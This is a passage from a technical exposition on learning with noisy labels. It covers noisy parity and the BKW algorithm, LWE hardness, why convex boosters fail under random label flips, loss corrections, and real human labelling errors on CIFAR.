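In the small example, the third label enters the calculation of all three unknowns. If it is wrong, all three answers are wrong.

In general, a sum of t noisy labels is correct if chance flipped an even number of them. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the probability of this as

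½ + ½(1 − 2η)^t.

If each correct label scores +1 and each flipped label scores −1, the average score is 1 − 2η. The sum of t labels is correct when the product of their scores is +1. If the flips are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (1 − 2η)^t.

The signal therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of equations added. With 100 attributes, Gaussian elimination typically expresses each unknown as a sum of about 50 labels. At η = 0.1 the signal is then 0.8^50, or about 0.000014, so the sum gives the correct value 50.0007% of the time. A majority vote would need about 5 billion independent sums to detect this bias. With 200 attributes, it would need more than 10^19.

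A learner can instead try to draw a sample with no label errors, as in Kearns and Li's general conversion. It repeatedly draws about 100 examples, solves the equations as if every label were correct, and tests the result on a few hundred others. At η = 0.1, a set of 100 labels is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, which is manageable. With 200 attributes, the learner needs about 200 correct labels, which happens about once in 1.4 billion tries. Cryptographers use refined versions of this method, called information set decoding. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, describes these as the best known classical attacks and notes that they take exponential time at the settings cryptographers care about.

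The noisy labels contain enough information to identify the target parity. When all instances are equally likely, any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of them. At η = 0.1, the target contradicts 10% of the labels and every other parity contradicts 50%. By the 1/ε bound for random classification noise, about 450 examples are enough to single out one parity among the 2^100 possibilities. But checking 2^100 candidates at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. According to *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, constant noise hardly changes the problem in terms of information but seems to change the computational problem entirely.

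### Why averages reveal almost nothing

Statistical queries give the learner only averages, and for parity functions these are not enough, even with clean labels.

With labels of +1 and −1, the answer to a query depends on the target f only through the average of b(x)·f(x), where b takes values between −1 and 1. Two different parities agree on half of all instances, so they are uncorrelated, and a single function b cannot correlate strongly with many of them. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the averages of b(x)·f(x) sum to at most 1 over all 2ⁿ parities f. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have an average larger than τ in absolute value.

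For every other parity, zero is a valid answer to this part of the query, so the learner learns only that the target is not one of the 1/τ² exceptions. With 100 attributes and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the roughly 10^30 candidates, so a learner would need about 10^24 queries to eliminate most of them.

This argument does not rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. Blum and his co-authors cite a general form of it. If a class contains d nearly uncorrelated rules, a statistical query algorithm that does noticeably better than guessing needs at least ½d^(1/3) queries, or a tolerance as small as the reciprocal of that number.

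### The Blum, Kalai and Wasserman algorithm

Gaussian elimination works on clean data by combining examples, but it combines too many of them to work under noise. The Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (BKW) algorithm collects far more examples than are needed to identify the target, so that it can derive the same equations from much shorter sums of examples.

Suppose there are 100 attributes, all combinations are equally likely, and the learner divides them into four blocks of 25.

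1. It draws 4 × 2^25 examples, about 134 million.
2. It groups them by their last block, which can take 2^25 values. In each group it picks one example, adds it to all the others, labels included, and discards it. Because the examples in a group share the same last block, every sum has only zeros there. At most 34 million examples are lost.
3. It does the same with the third block and then the second. At least 34 million examples remain, each a sum of eight originals, with non-zero bits only in the first block.
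4. It looks for an instance whose first bit is 1 and whose other bits are all 0. The label of that instance is an estimate of s₁.

The last step succeeds about 63% of the time. When it fails, the learner starts again with new examples. The grouping uses only the instances, so the errors in the eight labels are still independent. At η = 0.1 the signal is 0.8^8, or 0.168, so each estimate is correct 58% of the time. A majority vote over about 540 estimates from separate batches reduces the chance of error to less than one in 2,000. The learner then finds the other bits in the same way, with the blocks shifted.

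The number of blocks involves a trade-off. More blocks mean shorter blocks and so fewer groups to fill, but each extra round doubles the length of the sums. Blum and colleagues use about ½ log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits. The sums then contain about √n/2 labels, and the cost of recovering their weak signal is small next to the cost of filling the groups. For any fixed noise rate below one half, the total number of examples and the running time are both

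2^O(n/log n).

The logarithm in BKW's exponent is a modest gain over 2ⁿ and appears only on large problems. With 100 attributes and 10% noise, redrawing until the data are clean is much faster than BKW. With 1,000 attributes and 25% noise, redrawing takes about 2^415 tries and BKW with five blocks needs roughly 2^240 examples, so both are infeasible in practice.

In principle, much shorter sums exist. Blum and colleagues point out that an algorithm that could find nearly the smallest set of examples adding up to a given instance would reduce the time to 2^O(√n), but nobody has found such an algorithm.

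### A class that statistical queries cannot learn

The small gain was enough to settle whether every class that is efficiently learnable under RCN is also efficiently learnable from statistical queries, which had been an open question about Kearns's model.

Blum and his co-authors considered parity functions whose secret list uses only the first k attributes, where k is about log n × log log n. With 65,536 attributes, k is 64. This class contains n^(log log n) parities, all uncorrelated with one another. That number grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the class, and trying every candidate is also too slow. BKW only has to handle k attributes, so it takes time 2^O(k/log k), which is polynomial in n because k/log k is about log n.

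The algorithm's running time is polynomial for each fixed noise rate η, but it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) as η approaches one half. The usual definition of efficient learning under RCN does not allow this growth.

The same paper proves that the statistical query model gains little from allowing queries about several examples at once, such as how often two random examples have the same label and an even number of attributes in common. If a class is learnable from queries about groups of O(log n) examples, ordinary queries are already enough to do noticeably better than guessing on it.

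### Turning adversarial errors into random ones

Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved that, when instances are uniformly distributed, an algorithm that learns parities with random label noise can be converted into one that tolerates adversarial label noise. Their method makes the adversarial noise look random.

Suppose the secret list contains attributes 1 and 2, and an adversary mislabels every traveller who has both attributes 3 and 4, a quarter of the total. For each example, the learner tosses two coins. If the first lands heads, the learner switches each of attributes 1 and 3 between present and absent, and flips the label. If the second lands heads, it switches attributes 1 and 4 in the same way and flips the label.

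Reversing attribute 1 changes the correct answer, and the learner flips the label each time to match, so this doesn't change which labels are wrong. But attributes 3 and 4 are now random, so they no longer show where the errors are. The result is random classification noise with η = 0.25, because a quarter of the labels are still wrong and every kind of traveller is equally likely to have a wrong label.

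The learner does not know the secret list, so it picks m sets of attributes at random. It tosses one coin per set and, on heads, flips every attribute in the set and the label. This preserves the target's agreement with the labels if every set contains an odd number of attributes from the secret list, which happens with probability 2^(−m). Any other parity that shares an even number of attributes with at least one of the sets loses all its agreement with the labels, because that set's coin flips the label without changing the parity's answer.

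This removes every adversarial pattern, not just simple ones, because any function of yes-or-no attributes is a weighted sum of parities, and when the random sets suit the target, each competing parity still survives with probability only 2^(−m). If the algorithm for random noise uses T examples, making 2^m somewhat larger than T² leaves a remnant too weak for the algorithm to detect. The learner tries about 2^m random choices of sets, runs the algorithm on each disguised sample, and keeps the parity that contradicts the fewest of the original labels.

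The procedure uses only polynomially more resources than the algorithm it starts from. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) recounts that combining it with BKW gives a subexponential algorithm for adversarial label noise as well.

So random noise is not always computationally easier than adversarial noise, though it appears to be for conjunctions and halfspaces. For parities under the uniform distribution, either both problems have a polynomial-time algorithm or neither does. One direction is immediate, since agnostic noise includes random flips as a special case.

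Random noise is still easier in another respect, because the learner can identify the target with enough data. In the example with attributes 3 and 4, the target contradicts a quarter of the labels, but so do the parity of attributes 1, 2 and 3 and the parity of attributes 1, 2 and 4, so the learner cannot tell which of the three the adversary started from, however much data it has. Under random flips at the same rate, the target contradicts a quarter of the labels and every other parity contradicts half. The reduction equalises computing time but does not remove this difference. It also depends on the uniform distribution, because the altered instances have to look like genuine ones.

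Feldman and his co-authors showed that learning a rule that depends on only k of n attributes, from noise-free and uniformly distributed examples, reduces to learning a noisy parity of at most k attributes. They gave a similar reduction for DNF formulas.

### The problem in late 2026

No one has improved on the exponent n/log n. Kothari, Lin and Manohar wrote in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) that BKW and a variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky were still the best known algorithms after more than 20 years. Lyubashevsky's variant needs far fewer examples because it creates more by adding together small random groups of the originals. The new examples are noisier, which raises the running time.

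| Method, for a fixed noise rate | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination, clean labels only | About n | Polynomial |
| Trying every parity | Order n | About 2ⁿ |
| BKW | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |
| Lyubashevsky's variant, for any small γ > 0 | n^(1+γ) | 2^O(n/log log n) |

Kothari and colleagues studied a related task called refutation. The algorithm is given a semirandom linear system, in which the instances are arbitrary and the labels are coin tosses, and has to certify that no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of the labels. BKW itself does not solve this task, because failing to find a good parity does not prove that none exists.

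Their algorithm also groups examples by blocks, but it adds together pairs within each group instead of adding one example to all the others. If a parity agrees with more of the original examples than it disagrees with, by a margin of a fraction g of the total, and the groups are equal in size, then its margin on the new examples is at least g². After the last block, every instance consists only of zeros, for which every parity predicts 0. The balance of 0s and 1s among the final labels therefore limits how well any parity could have fitted the original data. To keep the number of examples from growing too fast, the algorithm forms pairs only within small subgroups. It takes time 2^O(n/log n), like BKW.

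They also proved that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimisation methods, is slower than the new algorithm on a family of dense systems, where it would need roughly 2^Ω(n) time. The hierarchy does capture the best known algorithms for sparse equations, which involve only a few unknowns each. Lower bounds for sum-of-squares, like those for statistical queries, therefore do not show how hard noisy parity is for algorithms in general.

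Noisy parity is believed to be hard mostly because decades of attempts to solve it efficiently have failed. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing* gives some theoretical support by showing that the problem is hard on average if a certain decoding problem is hard in the worst case. The result applies only when the noise rate is within 1/poly(n) of one half, and the decoding problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. Shiu looked for a faster quantum method that would generate fresh equations from old ones, but this exploratory work did not produce a faster algorithm. The security of HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, depends on the same kind of problem being hard.

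### Learning with errors is a separate assumption

Several of the hardness results for halfspaces assume that a different problem, learning with errors (LWE), is hard. Its noisy equations also share a secret, but the arithmetic is modulo a larger number q, and each right-hand side is off by a small amount instead of being flipped. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses q = n² and errors of order √n. With n = 100, the numbers run from 0 to 9,999 and a typical error is a few tens, whereas modulo 2 the only possible error is a flip.

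The hardness of LWE has better theoretical support than that of noisy parity, because an algorithm for LWE would also solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard in the worst case. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short vector between two of its points. An algorithm for either LWE or noisy parity would not automatically solve the other.

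Adding equations in blocks also works for LWE if the initial errors are small enough. In *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, Lin and Vasudevan (2026) proved that LWE can be solved in time 2^O(n/log log n), with only slightly more than n equations, when the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The result does not cover errors of order √n.

Two discoveries in autumn 2026 raised the question of whether LWE is still a safe assumption. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes fully exponential time. Anthropic published its algorithm as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

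2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

This exponent is larger than both BKW's n/log n and n^β for every fixed β below 1. The Massart result for halfspaces assumes only that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(n^β), so even an LWE algorithm as fast as the new one for 3-SAT would not contradict that assumption. Vardi's paper, which appeared in November, still relies on the hardness of LWE to prove new results, including that small decision trees are hard to learn from clean labels.

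The second discovery concerned lattices directly. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, whose results came from an internal version of its Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured relatives of LWE. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n) for a fixed number of structured components of size n, which is far below exponential.

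The halfspace results use plain LWE, whose equations have no such structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and that other findings in the papers strengthen the theoretical basis for these systems. The assumption behind the halfspace results therefore still stands and, if anything, has slightly more support than before. The panel also mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these also target structured lattices.

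Even for structured lattices, the quantum algorithm is a theoretical advance and not a practical one. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only when the structured components are extremely large, whereas the standard encryption schemes use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against the weakest settings of those standards. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had also found weaknesses in other cryptography, but said that these were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

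## Standard algorithms that random flips can defeat

Researchers have designed or adapted efficient algorithms specifically to learn conjunctions and halfspaces under random classification noise (RCN). But many commonly used algorithms make no allowance for wrong labels, and some fail under RCN on data they would learn perfectly with clean labels. The best-known failures involve boosting, which combines many weak rules, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one.

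### Boosting as the search for a low loss

Suppose the customs official consults several advisers. Adviser i gives each traveller x a rating hᵢ(x) between −1 (certainly innocent) and +1 (certainly a smuggler). A boosting algorithm, or booster, chooses a weight αᵢ for each adviser and adds up the weighted ratings:

F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …

The prediction is the sign of this score, F(x), and the score's magnitude measures confidence. With labels y of +1 and −1, the product z = y·F(x) is positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't.

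Finding the weights that contradict the fewest labels can be computationally hard, so boosters instead minimise the average of a smooth function φ(z), called a loss or potential. AdaBoost, the most famous booster, uses e^(−z), and LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both functions are convex, meaning their slope never decreases as z grows. A convex function has no local minimum above its lowest value, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill approaches that value.

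In each round, the booster weights every example by the steepness of φ at its current z, finds the adviser whose ratings best match the weighted labels, and adjusts that adviser's weight. In AdaBoost, a label that the vote contradicts with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one it agrees with equally strongly. On clean data, this focuses the booster on its remaining mistakes, but under RCN, the labels that a good rule contradicts most confidently are the flipped ones.

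Early experimenters noticed that AdaBoost did badly on noisy data, and many blamed its exponential weights. The variants LogitBoost and MadaBoost use gentler losses whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit. Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that switching to a gentler convex loss does not solve the problem.

### Four smugglers and two advisers

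The theorem covers every convex loss φ(z) that has a continuous slope, never increases, has a negative slope at z = 0 and approaches zero as z grows. For every such loss and every noise rate η strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of four examples that some weighted vote classifies correctly with a positive margin γ. However, the vote that minimises the average loss under RCN misclassifies two of the four, which is no better than random guessing.

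All four examples are smugglers, and two are identical. The table uses γ = 0.05. The last two columns give the scores under AdaBoost's loss at η = 0.2, first for the best vote that uses only adviser 1 and then for the best vote overall.

| Smuggler | Copies | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Score, adviser 1 only | Score, lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
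| Puller | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Penalizer | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Adviser 1 alone is right about everyone. With clean labels, the booster could keep raising that adviser's weight, and the loss would fall towards zero. With noise, the average loss of a smuggler with score F is 0.8e^(−F) + 0.2e^F, which is lowest at F = 0.69 and then rises. Adviser 1 would need a weight of about 14 to bring the three weakly rated smugglers up to 0.69. The large-margin example would then also score about 14, and its loss would be about a million each time its label was flipped.

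The large-margin example therefore keeps adviser 1's weight near 0.8, which leaves the other three scores close to zero. Only adviser 2 can now reduce the loss much further. Extra weight on adviser 2 raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each of the two penalizers' scores, so the total loss keeps falling even after the penalizers' scores turn negative. At the minimum, the advisers' weights are 0.79 and 1.38. The puller's loss has dropped from 0.98 to 0.84, and each penalizer's has risen from 0.98 to 1.02. The average loss over all four examples is therefore lower than with adviser 1 alone, although half of the verdicts are wrong.

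The same mechanism works for any loss that the theorem covers. Near a score of zero, the slopes are about equal, so one puller whose score changes five times as fast outweighs two penalizers. Because a convex loss is at least as steep for negative z as at zero, the loss from a contradicted label grows at least in proportion to the prediction's confidence. If the learner instead counts disagreements, a contradicted label adds 1 to the count however confident the prediction is, and random flips then leave the ranking of the rules unchanged.

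The theorem allows the data set to depend on the loss and the noise rate, so it does not imply that one data set defeats every booster. With AdaBoost's loss and this layout, the failure appears at η = 0.2 when γ is below about 0.08, and at η = 0.01 when γ is below about 0.05. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ. They note that "smooth" boosters, which avoid putting much weight on any one example, can tolerate even malicious noise at such rates.

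Stopping early, a common precaution against overfitting, does not help. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the bad vote uses a single adviser, and the booster then reaches that vote in its first round. For a booster with a fixed cap on the sum of the weights, they use a different data set in which all the ratings are tiny. The capped scores stay near zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line, so the booster reduces the loss as much by raising scores that are already correct as by fixing wrong ones. It gives all the weight to one adviser and misclassifies nearly half of the examples. The same would happen on clean labels with a cap this tight, so the failure in this part of the theorem is due more to the cap than to the noise.

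The theorem uses base classifiers with graded outputs. To test base classifiers with only yes-or-no outputs, Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no attributes, again divided into large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers. A simple majority vote over the 21 attributes classifies every clean example correctly. After 10% random flips and 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) reports that when LogitBoost was run on a problem of this kind, mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers kept large weights, as predicted, while each penalizer had a small weight.

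### Is the loss or the class of rules to blame?

Many later papers summarised the theorem as "noise defeats convex boosters". Reid and Williamson (2009) were more cautious in *Composite Binary Losses*, where they called it unclear whether the weakness lay in the loss, the algorithm or their combination. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, pointed to a third component, the class of rules.

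Their argument starts from a paradox. The usual convex losses are proper, meaning that the prediction with the lowest average loss is the true probability of each label. In the four-smuggler example, every traveller carries the label "smuggler" with probability 1 − η, so the ideal prediction gives everyone the same score and classifies all four correctly. But a weighted vote of the two advisers cannot give all four travellers that score, because adviser 1 rates one of them twenty times as highly as the others.

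Decision trees do not have this problem. A tree sorts travellers into groups, called leaves, by testing their features, and each leaf has its own score. If a share p of the travellers in a leaf are smugglers, the share labelled "smuggler" is η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above one half exactly when p is. Mansour and his co-authors built a booster that can use several classes of rule. With the same convex losses, it fails on the four-smuggler data when it uses weighted votes but finds the ideal prediction in a single round when it uses trees. It also succeeds with nearest-neighbour rules, which classify a traveller by the most similar travellers in the sample.

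Everyone in these data is a smuggler, which makes the comparison look easier than it is, because a tree can succeed without any tests. A third adviser who always answers "smuggler" would fix the weighted vote too, because a weight of 0.69 on that adviser and zero on the others gives every traveller the ideal score. This fix fails if the data also contain a mirror image of each traveller, with all the ratings and the label reversed. By symmetry the constant adviser then gets no weight, and the booster is again wrong about half of the examples. A tree still succeeds with one test, whether adviser 1's rating is positive. The class of rules therefore matters even when travellers' labels differ.

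However, the reply assumes the learner trains on the whole domain, so it does not address how well the trees would classify new travellers. Its bound on the number of rounds is also exponentially larger for trees than for weighted votes. If the advisers beat guessing by 0.1 and the target error is 0.1, the bound, ignoring constants, is 10,000 rounds for votes and e^10,000 for trees.

Long and Servedio had anticipated part of the argument, writing that their proof relies on linear votes and that a booster free to choose any function could make the loss on every error equally small by keeping its confidence equally low everywhere. The published version of the reply, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), has a more measured title, and the full title adds that the outcome depends on the model. The failure needs both a convex loss of the usual kind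 and a restricted class of functions, and changing either one can prevent it. A user who wants to keep a linear rule, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, has to change the loss.

One option is to use a non-convex loss. Yoav Freund's BrownBoost algorithm does this, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) gives experimental evidence that BrownBoost withstands random flips. With a non-convex loss, however, moving downhill is no longer guaranteed to reach the lowest value.

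### Boosters with a guarantee

*Boosting in the presence of noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2005), which predates the theorem, presents a booster that provably tolerates RCN. The algorithm modifies a method by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester and does not minimise a loss over weighted votes. It starts with all travellers in one group, splits groups according to the verdicts of weak rules, and merges groups with similar shares of smugglers to limit their number. Finally, it corrects for the noise and gives each group the verdict that fits most of its members. Changing one label hardly changes the weight the algorithm gives that example, so flipped labels cannot dominate as they do in AdaBoost.

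A weak learner, the algorithm that supplies the weak rules, only has to do slightly better than guessing. If most travellers are innocent, it may do so by labelling every traveller "innocent", which is no use to the booster. To get a useful rule, the booster must give it a sample with equal numbers of smugglers and innocent travellers. Suppose that 30% of travellers are smugglers and η = 0.2. The booster discards 80% of the examples labelled "innocent" and relabels about a third of those labelled "smuggler" as "innocent". Half of the remaining travellers are then smugglers, and 37% of the labels in each group are wrong, so the sample still follows RCN, but at a higher rate.

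This stops working when smugglers are rarer than wrong labels. If only 10% of travellers are smugglers, then at η = 0.2 just 31% of those labelled "smuggler" really are. The booster cannot build a large, varied sample in which half are smugglers, no matter how it selects its examples. If it repeats the same few travellers, the weak learner can memorise their labels.

Kalai and Servedio's booster guarantees a clean error of η + ε, not ε. They prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient booster that uses only the rules a weak learner returns (a black-box booster) can get below η. The limit does not apply to algorithms designed for a particular class, such as the halfspace algorithm of Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala. A black-box booster can also still succeed on the four-smuggler data. Long and Servedio point out that for η below one quarter, a booster of this type gets more than three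 quarters of the four examples right, and so all four.

A slightly better weak learner removes the limit. Kalai and Servedio define an "okay" learner as one whose rules beat guessing when smugglers and innocent travellers get equal total weight, whatever their actual shares, so always answering "innocent" no longer qualifies. With an okay learner that tolerates RCN, their booster reaches any desired accuracy.

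Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient booster for Massart noise with a maximum flip rate of η. Its error on noisy labels is close to η, so when every flip rate equals η, its error on clean labels is close to zero. This does not contradict Kalai and Servedio's limit, because the weak learner must itself tolerate Massart noise, which makes it more useful to the booster.

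In the example with 10% smugglers, such a booster could keep all the "smuggler" labels and only 35% of the "innocent" ones, so that the two labels are equally common. About 42% of the innocent travellers in this sample have wrong labels, but only 8% of the smugglers do. Because the rates differ, a weak learner for RCN is not guaranteed to work on this sample, but one for Massart noise is. Answering "innocent" every time would now contradict half of the labels. According to the paper, a harder noise model does not always make boosting harder.

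The Massart booster still cannot take advantage of instances whose labels are rarely wrong. Diakonikolas and his co-authors prove, again assuming one-way functions, that no efficient black-box booster can achieve a noisy error noticeably below η, even when OPT is far lower. The efficient algorithms for halfspaces under Massart noise also reach a noisy error of only about η.

### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

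A learner that wants to keep a weighted vote can change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a general formula. Let ℓ(t, y) be the original loss of a score t on label y, and let η₊ and η₋ again be the flip rates for smugglers and innocent travellers. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − η₋ᵧ)·ℓ(t, y) − ηᵧ·ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋),

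where ηᵧ is the flip rate of the label y and η₋ᵧ that of the opposite label. Under RCN this becomes

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − η)·ℓ(t, y) − η·ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the possible flips, the corrected loss equals the original loss on the correct label. With LogitBoost's loss at η = 0.2, a smuggler with a score of 3 has an original loss of 0.05. The corrected loss is −0.95 when the label is "smuggler" and 4.05 when it is "innocent". The label is correct 80% of the time, so the corrected loss also averages 0.05.

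For this particular loss, the correction amounts to subtracting a straight line:

ℓ̃ = ln(1 + e^(−z)) − ηz/(1 − 2η).

The learner gains a little each time a label agrees with a confident score, and on average this gain exactly compensates for the flipped labels. The corrected loss is still convex, but it has no lower bound, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it. Applying the same formula to the Perceptron's loss gives the unequal steps of the Perceptron that learns halfspaces under RCN.

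Not every convex loss stays convex after correction. Natarajan and his co-authors show that a convex loss does if it has the same curvature for both labels at every score, as LogitBoost's loss and the squared loss do. AdaBoost's exponential loss does not, and its corrected version is concave at high scores. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), used in support vector machines, also becomes non-convex, but they show that the learner can minimise a convex approximation instead.

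The correction makes the loss steeper by a factor of up to 2/(1 − η₊ − η₋), which magnifies sampling error. The number of examples needed to compensate grows with the square of this factor, which under RCN is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². In one of the paper's experiments, the methods achieved over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted, on synthetic data that no straight line separates perfectly. The theory assumes that the learner knows the flip rates, but in the experiments they were tuned by cross-validation, that is, by trying several values and testing the results on held-out data.

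Errors in the assumed rate leave part of the noise uncorrected. If the learner assumes a rate η′ but the labels of instance x flip at rate η(x), the average corrected version of LogitBoost's loss is

clean loss + [(η(x) − η′) / (1 − 2η′)] × f(x)·F(x).

The learner is still penalized for being confidently right where labels flip more often than assumed, as in the four-smuggler example, and is rewarded for raising correct scores that are already high where labels flip less often. Under RCN, one good estimate of η removes the extra term everywhere, but no single η′ can do so when the flip rate varies with the instance.

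### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no correction. A loss is symmetric if φ(z) + φ(−z) equals the same constant C for every z. Under RCN its average for an instance is

(1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z) = (1 − 2η)φ(z) + ηC,

with z calculated from the correct label. Random flips therefore shrink all the differences between rules by the same factor and keep the rules in order, and the learner need not know η. Counting disagreements has this property, because a verdict always contradicts exactly one of the two labels. Ghosh and colleagues are among those who have studied such losses more generally.

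A convex loss that satisfies the symmetry condition must be a straight line. The condition makes φ(z) equal to C − φ(−z), which is concave when φ is convex, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proposes the line φ(z) = 1 − z and calls it the unhinged loss, because it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. The theorem does not apply to it because, like the corrected losses, it has no lower bound.

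When the length of the weight vector is bounded, the weights that minimise the unhinged loss point in the direction of the average of y·x, where x is the vector of an instance's ratings. Random flips multiply the length of this average by 1 − 2η without changing its direction. For the four smugglers with γ = 0.05, the average points along (1.15, 0.15), and the vote classifies all four correctly at any noise rate below one half.

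A loss that tolerates random flips can still produce an inaccurate classifier. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a data set that a linear rule separates with a margin, but on which the unhinged loss leads to a 50% error even when every label is correct. As before, every traveller is a smuggler. For γ = 0.05, a quarter of the travellers have ratings (1, 0), another quarter have about (0.05, 1), and the remaining half have (0.05, −0.1). The average points along (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a negative score, so the rule misclassifies half of the travellers. Adding random flips does not increase this error.

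The unhinged loss fails here because it is linear, so it falls as much when a learner becomes more confident in a correct prediction as when it moves closer to correcting a wrong one. The tight cap on the weights in the 2010 theorem caused trouble for the same reason. van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong penalty on the length of the weight vector makes most standard learners behave as if they used the unhinged loss, so they become robust to random flips but also subject to the same failures. These failures may matter less in practice than the example suggests, since Long and Servedio cite experiments in which the unhinged loss was reasonably accurate on natural data.

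If the flip rate depends on the instance, the factor 1 − 2η(x) varies too, and a symmetric loss in effect gives less weight to instances with noisier labels. A rule that already has the lowest possible loss on every instance remains the best, so a perfect rule remains the best when the learner counts disagreements. The unhinged loss has no lowest value, so this guarantee does not apply to it. In the four-smuggler example, if 45% of labels are wrong for the large-margin example and the penalizers but none are wrong for the puller, the average of y·x points along (0.16, 0.24), and the vote misclassifies both penalizers. If 45% of labels were wrong for all four smugglers, the vote would classify them all correctly.

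## Whether real label errors behave like random flips

A learner can cancel out random flips when every instance has the same flip rate. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors among the causes of wrong labels. A failing sensor might come close to random classification noise, but ambiguity affects some instances more than others.

### Human errors on small pictures

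Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether real label errors behave like random flips using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images showing ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They paid online workers to relabel its 50,000 training images, three workers per image, and treated the official labels as correct. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time.

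The published rates imply that when one worker mislabelled an image, another worker also got it wrong at least 25% of the time. If the errors were independent, that rate would be 18%. All three workers chose the same wrong label on about 240 images, compared with about three if errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. For some of the 240, the official label may be the wrong one. Overlapping errors also make voting less useful. The majority label was wrong on 9.0% of images, compared with about 6% if errors were independent.

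Part of this overlap arises because trucks look like automobiles, and noise that depends only on the true class could reproduce that. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures. Workers mislabelled the five clusters of deer in different ways. If errors depended only on the class, differences that large would arise by chance with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, according to a statistical test.

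The same team relabelled CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with one worker per image, and 40% of those labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. This is worse than Massart noise, under which the correct label is always the most likely one, and more data of the same kind would not help. Some of the "errors" were not really errors, because the picture had more than one correct label, whereas the theory assumes only one. For example, pictures of a man holding a flatfish were usually officially labelled "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

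To measure the harm, Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same error rate and the same confusions between classes. For the synthetic labels, they chose at random which trucks to mislabel as automobiles. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images after ordinary training.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, synthetic errors |
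|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, official | 0 | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, official | 0 | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

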